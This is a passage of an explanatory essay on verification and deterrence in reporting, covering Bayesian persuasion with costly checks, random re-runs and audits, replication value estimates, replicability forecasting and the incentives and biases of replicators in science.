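Unlike a penalty, the bonus also compensates honest senders for false alarms. In the harder example, where a is 0.48 and L is 5g, a bonus of about 4.7g would leave an honest sender no worse off on average than with no re-runs, and would reduce the required rate from 0.41 to 0.21. The receiver pays the bonus about once in every nine honest reports, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how g compares with the cost of a re-run.

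## How the prospect of a check changes what the sender shows

The calculation of a deterrent re-run rate assumed a fixed set of possible reports and a penalty. But senders also decide what evidence to produce, and a receiver who can check may get better evidence without punishing anyone. Economists study this choice with Bayesian persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The sender designs a test, announces the design and must report whatever result it gives. The receiver knows what the sender wants, updates its beliefs correctly on the result and then acts.

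### A project with a 30% chance of being good

Suppose a project is good with probability 0.3. The receiver gets +1 for accepting a good project, −1 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for rejecting either. The receiver therefore accepts if the probability that the project is good, given the evidence, is at least 0.5. The sender wants the project accepted whether it is good or bad.

If a test revealed the truth, the receiver would accept 30% of the time. The sender can do better with a lenient test that passes every good project and 3/7 of the bad ones. Then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of projects pass, and half of those are good, which is just enough for the receiver to accept them. The receiver earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 on average, no more than it would earn by rejecting everything.

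Now suppose the receiver can learn the truth before deciding, but doing so lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. At belief μ, accepting at once gives an expected payoff of 2μ − 1, while checking first and accepting only a good project gives μ − 0.1. Accepting at once is at least as good when μ ≥ 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.9 the receiver checks, so a pass on the lenient test is no longer enough for acceptance. The sender's best response is a stricter test that passes every good project but only 1 in 21 bad ones. A third of projects pass, the receiver's belief after a pass is 0.9, and the receiver accepts without checking.

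| | No check possible | Check available, no evidence | Check available, sender's best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects accepted | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Bad projects among those accepted | 50% | None | 10% |
| Projects checked | None | All | None |
| Receiver's average payoff | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

For any cost c below 0.5, the receiver earns 0.3(1 − 2c)/(1 − c), so a lower cost is always better for the receiver here. If the cost is above 0.5, the receiver would never check, so the option to check changes nothing.

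*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) proves a more general result for receivers who can buy information of any precision. If evidence costs the sender nothing, the sender can supply whatever the receiver would have found out, so the receiver never needs to check. The threat of a check can only hurt the sender, and with two states and two actions it can only help the receiver.

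### Twenty secret attempts instead of a lenient test

The model can apply even to a sender who reports selectively and has not promised to disclose every result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender whose aims are plain to the receiver can get the same outcome without that promise, by repeating one experiment as often as possible and revealing only the most favourable result.

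In the example, suppose the sender can run a test 20 times. A good project passes every run, and a bad one passes each run with probability 2.8%. The chance that a bad project passes at least once is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 3/7, as with the lenient test. After seeing a pass, a receiver who knows about the 20 attempts is 50% confident that the project is good. A receiver who thinks there was only one attempt is 94% confident and would accept without a check, even though half the accepted projects are bad.

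Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in secret. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to use them, the sender does worse than one who must report everything. Such a sender would benefit from being able to prove that there were no other experiments.

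### Imperfect, random and promised checks

In practice, a check can be inconclusive. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) gives the example of a shopping platform that wants to sell products at a price of 0.6. A product's value to the customer equals its quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If customers cannot check quality, the platform recommends every product with quality above 0.2. Recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, the same as the price, so customers gain nothing on average by buying them.

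Yang then lets customers pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the quality 90% of the time. The platform raises its cutoff to 0.34 and tells customers to buy immediately if the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92. It leaves them to check the other recommended products, whose quality is either between 0.34 and 0.50 or above 0.92. Separating out the middle group discourages checks because a customer who buys one of those products loses little even if it is worth less than its price. The platform tolerates checks on the rest because customers still buy when a check doesn't reveal the quality.

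Sales fall from 80% of products to 51.6%. Yang puts the customer's gain at 0.0755, although the rounded cutoffs imply about 0.070. Both figures are close to the 0.08 that customers would earn if they knew every product's quality for free.

Yang also considers customers who learn the quality with a fixed probability, whatever the platform tells them. The platform then keeps its original cutoff of 0.2, because its recommendations matter only to customers who remain uninformed. Similarly, in the project example, if the receiver learned the truth about a random half of projects, the sender would still use the lenient test to persuade the receiver about the other half. Random re-runs therefore need a penalty to change what the sender shows. A receiver who checks whenever the evidence is weak can get better evidence without a penalty.

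A receiver can also set the checking rate after seeing the sender's plan but before seeing the result. Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh (2026) analyse this arrangement in *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification*. A more informative plan leaves fewer mistakes for a check to prevent, so the receiver checks less. Suppose that checking projects with probability q costs the receiver 0.2q². With the lenient test, the receiver checks 75% of projects and the sender gains acceptance 37.5% of the time. With a stricter test that passes only 2/7 of bad projects, the receiver checks half of all projects and the sender gains acceptance 40% of the time. The receiver then earns 0.15, net of checking costs.

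Pramanik and colleagues find that the prospect of a check never makes the sender show less. But the sender shows more only if better evidence reduces checking by enough to make up for the lost persuasion. With some cost functions it doesn't, and the sender keeps the lenient test.

### Checking the method instead of the truth

So far a check has revealed whether the project is good. Often, though, the receiver can only find out how the sender tested it, for example by reading the methods section carefully. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, finds that with this kind of check the sender can be unable to persuade the receiver at all, even when reading the method takes almost no effort.

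In the project example, suppose the receiver sees that a project passed but must spend resources to learn how strict the test was. If the sender expects the receiver to look, the sender's best choice is the lenient test, which leaves the receiver indifferent between accepting and rejecting a project that passes. But then the receiver gains nothing from a pass and has no reason to look. If the receiver doesn't look, the sender will use a test that every project passes. The receiver anticipates this and rejects every project, so neither side gains anything.

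Felgenhauer finds that persuasion becomes possible if the receiver can commit to a minimum strength of evidence. The best policy is to accept a checked result only if it proves the project good. The sender then sometimes runs a fully informative test and sometimes an uninformative one, and the receiver sometimes checks which it was. Persuasion is also possible if outside rules force the sender to choose between an informative test and an uninformative one.

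Letting the sender experiment in secret can help too. A receiver who discovers an unexpectedly weak test can suspect that the sender also ran a better one and hid the bad result. That suspicion justifies rejecting the report, which gives the sender a reason to use a strong test. In one of Felgenhauer's examples, the sender first runs a test that reveals the truth. If the result is bad, the sender sometimes runs a second test that always gives a good result and reports that instead. The receiver examines more than half of the favourable reports. This outcome depends on what the receiver believes about a sender who uses an unexpected test, and other beliefs could support other outcomes.

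*Costly verification and commitment in persuasion* (Zhou, 2023) studies a sender who announces a plan but may not follow it, and a receiver who can pay to see which plan the sender carried out. In both theory and a laboratory experiment, easier checks greatly improved communication when the sender was unlikely to be bound by the plan, but had little effect when the sender was likely to be bound. Receivers in the experiment responded less to the sender's degree of commitment than the theory predicts, which is consistent with two known errors, giving too little weight to prior probabilities and updating too little on new evidence. Senders mostly anticipated this and adjusted. Receivers who rely on intuition may therefore discount unbound senders too little.

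*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) predicts that binding the sender to a plan makes communication more informative when the receiver can't verify messages, but less informative when the receiver can. Commitment makes unverifiable messages believable. When messages are verifiable, the receiver suspects that a silent sender is hiding bad news, so the sender has to reveal a lot. Committing in advance to a vague plan lets the sender reveal less.

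### When cheaper checks leave the receiver worse off

When the receiver has more than two possible actions, the threat of a check can lead the sender to show less. Matysková and Montes describe a receiver who agrees with the sender about which direction to act in but tends to go further than the sender wants. Fairly strong evidence would tempt this receiver to investigate whether an extreme action was justified. As investigating becomes easier, the sender weakens the evidence to prevent an investigation, and the receiver ends up knowing less.

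Cheaper checks can also leave receivers worse off with only two actions, if evidence is costly for the sender to produce. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models receivers whose checking costs differ, and its formulas can be applied to the project with a prior of 0.3. Suppose checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, and the lenient test costs the sender 0.132. The sender uses the test, and receivers check 45% of the time and earn 0.11 on average. If checking costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, every receiver who sees a pass will check, so the test would win acceptance for only 30% of projects. Without any test, receivers would accept 18%, because some check anyway and find a good project. The extra 12 percentage points are worth less to the sender than the cost of the test, and no other test does better, so the sender stops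 producing evidence. Receivers then check more often, 60% of the time, but their average payoff falls to 0.09.

The sender also loses. The result holds only for some combinations of costs, but it is a reason not to judge a checking policy by the number of checks. A receiver who makes checks cheaper may also need to help pay for the sender's evidence.

### Reports that are sometimes uninfluenced

A sender may also be able to interfere with a report after announcing how it will be produced. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) suppose that a report follows the announced method with some probability, which they call its credibility. Otherwise the sender sees the truth and chooses the message. The receiver never learns which happened.

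In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 if the economy is good and loses 1 if it is bad. A small investment earns 3/4 if the economy is good and loses 1/4 if it is bad. The firm makes the large investment only if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, and makes the small one if it is between 25% and 75% sure.

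With full credibility, the leader chooses a report that is right three quarters of the time. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news, and earns 1/4 on average, the same as without a report. If credibility falls to 2/3, good news from this report is no longer convincing, so the leader chooses one that reveals the truth when nobody interferes. The leader always sends good news when interfering, but good news still leaves the firm exactly 75% sure that it is true. The firm's average profit rises to 1/3. If credibility falls any further, even a fully revealing report cannot justify a large investment. The leader then does best with an uninformative report, and the firm's average profit returns to 1/4.

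The firm gains from lower credibility because the leader had been hiding useful bad news, which was worthwhile because the firm has a middle option. The receiver of the 0.3 project has no middle option and never gains from lower credibility. As long as credibility is at least 4/7, the sender can still win acceptance 60% of the time by commissioning a more revealing test, and the receiver still earns nothing. Below 4/7, the receiver rejects every project.

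A random re-run fits this model if its result replaces the report and nobody tells the receiver. Credibility then equals the re-run rate. But an overseer usually knows which results come from a re-run, which can remove the advantage of low credibility. If the leader still chose the method and the firm could recognise uninfluenced reports, the leader would return to the less informative report and the firm would earn 1/4. If the firm could insist on the fully revealing method, it would earn 1/2 when it saw an uninfluenced report and 1/4 otherwise, an average of about 0.42 at a re-run rate of 2/3. The overseer should therefore control the method of the re-run as well as its frequency. The model also lets the sender invent any message when interfering, whereas a selective reporter has to find a real result to report.

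### Making omission costly can reduce fabrication

A check that deters one kind of misconduct can push senders towards another. *Evaluating Solutions for the Problem of False Positives* (Gall and Maniadis, 2017) models two researchers who compete for one place in a journal. Each can report honestly, omit dull results or fabricate. A researcher who fabricates wins the place over one who omits results, and either wins over one who reports honestly. If both do the same, the journal picks at random. Omission reduces a researcher's utility by m, which includes guilt, effort and the risk of punishment, and fabrication reduces it by a larger amount, f.

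Suppose publication is worth 10, omitting results lowers the sender's payoff by m = 4, and fabricating them lowers it by f = 7. Omission is enough to beat an honest rival, so fabrication is worthwhile only because the rival might be omitting results too. In equilibrium, honesty, omission and fabrication must have the same expected payoff, which gives an omission rate of 2f/10 − 1 = 0.4 and a fabrication rate of 1 − 2m/10 = 0.2. The omission rate therefore depends on f, and the fabrication rate on m.

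| Cost of omission | Cost of fabrication | Honest | Omit | Fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 7 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Above 5 | 7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 8 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | Above 9 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the cost of omitting results reduces fabrication, because researchers then face fewer embellished results that they could beat only by fabricating their own. Raising the cost of fabrication from 7 to 8 leaves fabrication unchanged and increases omission. If fabrication costs enough, nobody fabricates, but everyone omits results. Gall and Maniadis therefore favour reporting checklists over audits aimed at fraud.

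In this equilibrium, the honest share is 1 − 2(f − m)/10, where f is the cost of fabrication and m is the cost of omission. Re-runs therefore increase the honest share only if they raise m more than they raise f. Re-execution detects invented numbers but not selection, so it raises only f and would make honesty rarer. Replication with new data can raise both, but Gall and Maniadis know of no evidence on which rises more.

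The reduction in fabrication depends on the researchers being identical. Gall and Maniadis also give an example in which some researchers mind misconduct less than others and a third of papers get published. Without any policy, 29% of researchers omit results and 11% fabricate them. Preventing fabrication raises total misconduct slightly, from 39% to 41%. Preventing omission cuts the total to 21%, but doubles fabrication, which is now the only misconduct. Some researchers who would have omitted results now fabricate them because they have no milder way to get ahead.

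Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse fabrication is than omission, but the model treats them as equally bad. It also assumes that whoever commits the more severe offence always wins the competition. That assumption fits crowded journals better than it fits a receiver who judges each report on its merits. Gall and Maniadis consider the model most relevant to new fields and to research in which people collect their own data, since fabrication is harder when others can obtain the same dataset.

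## Which results to re-run, and how small a share can suffice

A receiver who can't re-run every report has to choose which to check. The best choice for correcting mistakes may not be the best one for deterring selective reporting.

### What one re-run is worth

A re-run is directly useful when it leads someone to make a better decision. Its value is roughly the probability that it overturns the result, multiplied by the benefit of changing the decisions based on that result. The re-run is worthwhile if this value exceeds its cost.

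Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, use almost the same rule, multiplying the value of being right about a claim by the probability of being wrong. Only future decisions count, so they measure value by citations per year instead of total citations. An article with 30 citations after three years and one with 90 after nine both average ten a year. They use sample size as a stand-in for the probability of being wrong. Both measures are rough, and citations in particular are a poor guide to a study's influence on medicine or policy.

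IFP put dollar figures on this reasoning for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It calculated the return on a replication as

(probability of overturning × research redirected × cost of an original paper) / cost of the replication

where research redirected is measured in papers. A return of 1 means that the replication is exactly as useful as spending the same money on new research.

A typical biomedical paper that will collect 50 citations in 15 years still has about 39 of them to come three years after publication. A failed replication at that point would prevent roughly ten. Most citations hardly affect the citing paper, and IFP's figures for how often a cited study shapes later work imply that each prevented citation redirects about 3.6% of a paper's worth of research. Preventing ten citations would therefore redirect about 0.36 papers' worth of research, or $109,000 at $300,000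 per paper. The replication has an 11% chance of overturning the finding, so the expected saving is about $12,000. Since the replication costs $75,000, it returns about $0.16 per dollar spent.

| Paper | Citations in 15 years | Chance it is unreliable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 11% | 0.16 |
| Influential and doubtful | 200 | 20% | 1.36 |
| Very influential and very doubtful | 600 | 33% | 7.77 |

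Replicating the influential, doubtful paper six years after publication instead of three lowers the return from 1.36 to 0.71.

IFP estimated that replication would return more than 1.5 for about 7% of NIH-funded papers. Replicating those 9,000 or so papers would cost $675 million a year, or 1.4% of the NIH budget. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had suggested spending at least 20% at his confirmation hearing for health secretary. But the 1.4% figure depends on the NIH being able to tell which papers will be influential and which are likely to be wrong.

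Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, also favour concentrating on influential findings. They simulated a community that runs 100 studies and either replicates every significant result before publication or publishes first and replicates only the results that attract interest. The community found about the same number of true and interesting effects either way, but replicating before publication took about ten more experiments, and nearly 40% more when a very good theory guided the research. The simulation counts only experiments, not the harm done when people act on a false finding before anyone replicates it.

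### The 11% and the $75,000

IFP got its 11% by adding the 3.5% of papers that the Institute for Replication's checks overturned and half of the 16.5% they weakened. Those checks covered economics and political science and mostly reused the original data, so the rate for biomedicine may be considerably higher. IFP calls the figure potentially conservative.

If a larger share of papers were wrong, many more would be worth replicating, but the typical paper still would not be. Even if half of typical papers were wrong, replicating one would return only 0.73. Replicating a random sample returns more than replicating the typical paper because a few papers receive a large share of all citations. Under the spread of citations IFP assumes, the average paper gets about 145, and replicating a random sample after three years would return roughly 0.6.

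The $75,000 figure is based on the cancer biology project, which dropped more than half of the papers it had planned to replicate. If the dropped papers would have cost more, $75,000 is too low. Doubling the cost would halve every return, and the influential, doubtful paper would no longer be worth replicating. Cheaper checks would raise the returns. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models re-analysed 180 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of the cases where they produced a usable estimate. A check that costs less than $12,000 would be worth running even on a typical paper, if it overturned as many findings.

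The formula counts only wasted research. It leaves out patients harmed by a false finding, the extra confidence that a successful replication provides, and any deterrence. A replication with a return below 1 may therefore still be worth the money.

### Can anyone pick out the doubtful results?

Citations help to identify influential findings but not doubtful ones, since Lewandowsky and Oberauer found that citations don't predict whether a finding will replicate. Researchers have therefore used human judgment and computer models to forecast which findings will replicate. In a prediction market, participants trade assets that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price serves as an estimate of the probability that it will.

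SCORE tried a prediction market and a structured group discussion called repliCATS. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares forecasts from both with the results of 37 replications. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports how well people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* covers the first two rounds of a public competition for automated forecasts, launched by the Center for Open Science in 2025. In the table, AUC is the chance that a forecaster rates a finding that replicated above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.50.

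| Forecaster | Findings tested | Correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 27 | 59% | – |
| Laypeople told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% | – |
| SCORE prediction market | 37 | 73% | 0.76 |
| SCORE group discussion | 37 | 68% | 0.76 |
| Machines, round 1 (median) | 132 | 51% | 0.53 |
| Machines, round 2 (median) | 130 | 63% | 0.66 |

The market was right 73% of the time, but on only 37 replications, so that figure could easily be off by 14 percentage points. However, Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, reports that SCORE's experts were also right about three quarters of the time on a larger set of 132.

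Machine forecasts have been less consistent. A presentation at Metascience 2019 described a model that reached an AUC of up to 0.78 on new studies, as good as SCORE's experts. But *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that SCORE's three systems could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't.

The competition's results have also varied. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, and every team did in the second. In the third, only eight of 15 did, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Even so, 61% of the findings that the machines rated highest in that round replicated, compared with 29%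 of those they rated lowest. The third round had just 41 findings, which came from health research instead of SCORE, so the decline may partly reflect the change of field. The organisers say in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that scores need to be consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts are a practical solution.

Forecasts of this quality are still useful for choosing what to re-run. Suppose 11% of papers are unreliable, and the forecasts for reliable and unreliable papers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.76, about a third of the papers in the eighth rated most doubtful would be unreliable, which matches IFP's best case. With an AUC of 0.66, the share would be about 22%. So good forecasts can roughly triple the return on a replication. Choosing a paper with 600 expected citations instead of 50 raises the return at least twelvefold, so a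 receiver with little time should consider how influential a paper is likely to be before how doubtful it looks.

### Why targeting needs a random sample beside it

Targeting re-runs weakens deterrence if senders can predict which results will be chosen. Suppose an overseer re-runs only the largest reported gains. A sender with 20 useless variants can then, at little risk, report the third best, which still shows an average gain of +1.13. Every report a sender might make must face at least the minimum re-run rate for deterrence, so a high average rate is not enough.

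Some targeting helps deterrence. The minimum re-run rate needed to deter selection is proportional to what the sender gains from it, so reports that bring larger rewards need more frequent checks. These reports often also influence the most decisions. Results in all other reports should still be re-run often enough to deter selection.

Targeting also distorts estimates of reliability. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The researchers re-ran the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the remaining 17. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but only four of the bottom 12. Re-running only the bottom 12 would have given a replication rate of 33%, and re-running only the top 12 would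 have given 83%.

The two random choices gave traders a reason to forecast every study. Without them, traders could not have earned anything by forecasting a study in the middle. The organisers also raised the payoffs on these studies to offset their low chance of selection. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes the same method for spot-checks, where every study has some chance of replication and doubtful ones have a higher chance. If a study has probability p of selection, its payoff is multiplied by 1/p.

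The same weights can correct an estimate of reliability. Each of the two randomly chosen studies in the decision market represents 17/2, or 8.5, studies. Neither replicated, so the weighted estimate for all 41 studies is 14/41, or 34%, compared with 54% for the 26 that the team repeated. If one of the two had replicated, the estimate would have been 55%, and if both had, 76%. Two random studies are far too few to measure reliability, although they were enough to preserve the traders' incentives.

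An overseer who receives 100 reports and can re-run 30 might do better with a larger random share. Suppose the overseer re-runs the ten most consequential reports and picks 20 of the other 90 by lottery. Each of those 90 then has a 22% chance of a re-run, just above the minimum in the easier deterrence example. If the re-runs contradict six of the ten and four of the 20, they contradict 33% of the reports checked. To estimate the rate for all 100 reports, the overseer weights each random re-run by 4.5, since 20 reports represent 90. The estimate is (6 + 4 × 4.5)/100, or 24%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

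### When replication fails to stop a decline in rigour

The deterrence condition assumes that senders compare average payoffs, but in a competition for a few jobs, only the highest scores may count. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories in such a competition. A lab that puts less effort into each study finishes more studies but gets more false positives. At the starting level of effort, 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive, and at the lowest level, 67% do. Only positive new findings are publishable, and labs with higher payoffs from their publications are more likely to produce new labs that copy their methods. Careful labs publish less and gradually disappear, even though no lab cheats or responds to incentives.

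Smaldino and McElreath then added replications, with a penalty of 100 times what a finding had earned if it failed to replicate. Effort declined more slowly but still fell to the minimum, even when half of all studies were replications.

Their explanation is that some careless labs are lucky. In a simpler version without new labs, replication could make careful labs better off on average, but the highest scores still went to careless labs that had escaped detection. If five careless labs each have a 70% chance of being caught, there is an 83% chance that at least one escapes.

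In the main simulation, the penalty probably also came too late. The model draws findings to replicate at random from as many as a million past results. With 100 labs each publishing at most one result per round, a million results cover at least 10,000 rounds. A lab lasts only about 100 rounds, so most failed replications would have concerned labs that no longer existed. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against re-running current reports while their senders can still be penalized.

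Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main conclusion. They also found a coding error that made the program ignore changes in each lab's tendency to replicate.

### Auditing 2% of papers

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added random audits to the same model. Auditors examine the whole record of one lab with at least 50 papers, and they know its true false positive rate. They close the lab if this rate puts it in the worst third of all labs. The audited lab, the lab it came from and the labs that came from it then put in more effort.

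Without audits, 0.2% of simulation runs avoided a collapse in rigour. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised this to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%. Keeping the audit frequency that led to the 1.35% share and changing one assumption at a time shows what produced the improvement.

| Assumption | Runs that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 71.4% |
| Auditors misjudge false positives by up to about 20% | 76.4% |
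| Auditors close no labs | 90.0% |
| Only connected labs improve | 42.6% |
| Only audited labs improve | 5.3% |
| No lab improves | 0.4% |
| Labs improve twice as much | 9.3% |
| All labs start with less effort | 0% |

Audits prevented the collapse almost entirely by improving conduct, especially among connected labs, rather than by closing labs. The model assumes this improvement instead of deriving it from the threat of an audit. If fear of a penalty were the only motive, a 1.94% audit rate would require a penalty of more than 50 times the gain, even with perfect audits. Too much improvement also did harm, because the improved labs published less and lost the competition.

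These audits do not repeat experiments, which Barnett and colleagues ruled out because it would take too long. But real auditors could hardly learn a lab's true false positive rate any other way. In a more realistic version, auditors counted only visible mistakes, such as a trial reporting a different outcome from the one it had planned. With fewer audits and smaller improvements, 53% of simulation runs avoided collapse, and false positives fell from 30 to 12 per 100 papers. The model never audits a lab twice, so a real lab might relax after its first audit.

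Barnett and colleagues estimated that auditing 1.94% of NIH-funded papers would cost $15.9 million a year. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, or one month of an auditor's salary. But they also assumed one auditor could cover ten papers a month, which would cut the cost to a tenth of that estimate. Both figures are far below IFP's $675 million, mainly because reading papers is much cheaper than repeating laboratory work.

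Funders could also reward rigour directly. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) simulated a funder that usually awards grants at random but sometimes gives one to the lab with the lowest false positive rate. When grants were small, giving even a small percentage of them to the most rigorous lab kept false discoveries low. Like Barnett's auditors, this funder has to know each lab's true error rate.

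## Who does the re-running and what they gain from it

In science, another researcher usually does the random audit or targeted re-run. That researcher gives up time they could have spent on original research, while everyone who uses the result shares the benefit.

### Why researchers rarely check each other

Replication does little for a researcher's career. Duvendack, Palmer-Jones and Reed (2017), in *What Is Meant by “Replication” and Why Does It Encounter Resistance*, report that economists tend to regard it as derivative, and that journals may expect it to attract fewer citations than original work. They found 188 replications in the top 50 economics journals since the late 1960s, and only 16 journals had ever published more than three.

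Checking a colleague's work can also make enemies. People may suspect replicators of malice, and both replicators and original authors have complained of bullying. A World Bank blog post points out that a young researcher may later depend on the senior author they challenged. It adds that original authors have little reason to help, because a confirmation hardly matters to them but a failure does. Using the authors' files, Chang and Li (2018) could reproduce the main results of only 22 of 67 economics papers. They usually failed because the files were missing, sometimes even at journals that required them.

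Estimates of how often economists replicate each other's work range from 0.1% to 60%. *Do Economists Replicate?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) compares three earlier reviews and adds a new count, the 0.9% in the table.

| Papers examined | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 126,505 in 50 leading journals, 1974–2014 | The paper is itself a replication | 0.1% |
| 29,682 in 50 leading journals, 2010–2020 | The paper directly challenges an earlier one, and its title or abstract makes this clear | 0.9% |
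| Development economics papers in ten leading journals, 2000–2015 | Someone published a replication of the paper | 3.3% (6.2% with working papers) |
| 70 in one 2010 volume of the *American Economic Review* | Someone replicated the paper, extended it or tested its robustness | 60% |

The two lower rates are shares of all published papers, and the two higher ones are shares of prominent papers that somebody followed up. The 60% also depends on a very broad definition of replication, which counts a study of water-saving technology in India as a replication of one about fertilizer on Ghanaian pineapple farms. In the same 70 papers, the reviewers found no re-executions and only two cases where someone repeated the same analysis on a new sample from the same population.

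A sender tempted to report selectively should give more weight to the 3.3% than to the 60%, because a failed extension seldom damages the original. IFP notes that researchers who can't recreate a well-known result often assume they made a mistake and move on without telling anyone.

### Models of the checker's choice

An early model by Mirowski and Sklivas (1991) includes an originator, a possible replicator and several researchers who might extend the work. According to *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015), nobody in the model replicates the work exactly unless editors force the originator to disclose enough about it, and extensions are more likely.

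In Kiri and colleagues' own model, both careful research and checking take effort. Suppose a publication is worth 10 units to its author, careful work takes 2 more units of effort than quick work, and quick work produces a flawed paper half the time. Checking a paper takes a colleague 1 unit of effort. If the colleague exposes a flaw, the colleague gains 4 units and the author loses the 10. As in the inspection game, both sides randomise. In equilibrium, half of the authors work quickly, a quarter of papers are flawed, and colleagues check 40% of papers.

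If the value of a publication is halved to 5, the share of flawed papers stays at a quarter, because it depends only on the colleague's costs and rewards. Colleagues then check 80% of papers instead of 40%, so they expose twice as many flaws. Halving the cost of a check reduces the share of flawed papers to an eighth. If a check costs more than 2, nobody checks, so half of all papers are flawed and none of the flaws are found.

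More checking can also discourage new research, because some projects that are worth doing quickly aren't worth the time it takes to do them carefully. Researchers who meet repeatedly may tacitly agree not to check each other's work.

*Collusive and Adversarial Replication* (2023) models such social ties as the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a replicator cares about the researcher's career. Suppose half of the effects that researchers test are real, but researchers report all of them as real. Suppose also that a replicator gains 1 from exposing a false report and 0.4 from confirming a true one, and loses 0.2 by running a check. Then only replicators whose tie is weaker than 0.25 will check. That is a quarter of replicators if ties are spread evenly, but it could be 6% in a more closely connected field.

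Suppose also that a researcher who finds nothing earns 1 by admitting it. Claiming an effect earns 2 if the claim stands and −1 if a replicator exposes it. With a 25% chance of a check, a false claim earns 1.25 on average, which is more than the researcher would earn by being honest. If an outside body also audits 20% of papers at random, the chance of a check rises to 40% and the average falls to 0.8, which is less. The audits work because random selection keeps the auditor from declining to check a friend's paper.

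Data sharing can help by making results easier to check. *Esteemed Colleagues* (2021) models a setting in which some authors present weak results as strong, and readers can verify strong-looking papers at a cost. If 30% of results are truly strong and exposing an inflated one gives the reader a payoff of 1, cutting that cost from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the share of weak results that authors inflate from 11% to 5%. This is more encouraging than Lacetera and Zirulia's finding that easier checks can increase undetected fraud, but authors in this model can't switch to a type of research that readers ignore.

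### The checker's own bias

If only exposed mistakes are rewarded, checkers have a reason to claim mistakes that aren't there. In *Incentives for Replication in Economics*, Galiani, Gertler and Romero call the preference for replications that overturn the original result "overturn bias". Almost all the journal editors they surveyed would in principle publish a replication that overturned the original, but only 29% would consider one that confirmed it. Galiani and colleagues studied checks of the original code and data, and believe this bias probably leads to many false claims of error.

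*Why Replications Do Not Fix the Reproducibility Crisis* (Druckman, Berinsky and Yamamoto, 2019) reports an experiment that tested for a similar bias among political scientists at US universities that grant PhDs. Each respondent read five descriptions of imaginary papers as an author and five as a reviewer, and those who had edited a journal read five more as an editor. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would submit, recommend or publish each paper.

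The descriptions varied at random. The paper was either the first test of its hypothesis or a replication of an earlier study, which had found a highly significant, significant or non-significant result. The significance of the new result also varied, as did the sample size, the type of data, and how exciting and surprising the paper was. All the papers seemed methodologically sound. Because each feature varied independently, the experiment could separate the effect of significance from that of, say, a larger sample.

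On average, respondents favoured significant results by about 20 percentage points. They also favoured replications that contradicted the earlier study, a preference Druckman and colleagues call gotcha bias. The respondents judged hypothetical papers, and many probably knew they shouldn't favour significant results, so their real decisions may differ.

When the original finding was significant, these two biases conflict, because a successful replication is significant but a failed one is more surprising. Suppose half of all replications succeed, and journals publish 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes. The published success rate would be 25%. If those two publication rates were swapped, it would be 75%. The success rate among published replications can therefore be too low or too high. A project such as SCORE avoids this problem by reporting every replication it finishes.

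Checkers also make debatable choices of analysis. Planet Money's *Don't hate the replicator, hate the game* (2026) followed a team re-analysing a paper on how Mexican cartels changed their crimes after a government crackdown. The team's leader said "we definitely want to find something", and they soon found that removing one cartel, Los Zetas, made the results insignificant. The authors replied that they had set out to study Los Zetas, so the test had removed the main part of their data. But they had never quite said so in the paper, and had grouped Los Zetas with several other new cartels. The team had exposed a real gap in the paper, but had not necessarily shown that its results were false.

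### Fixing the plan and the pay

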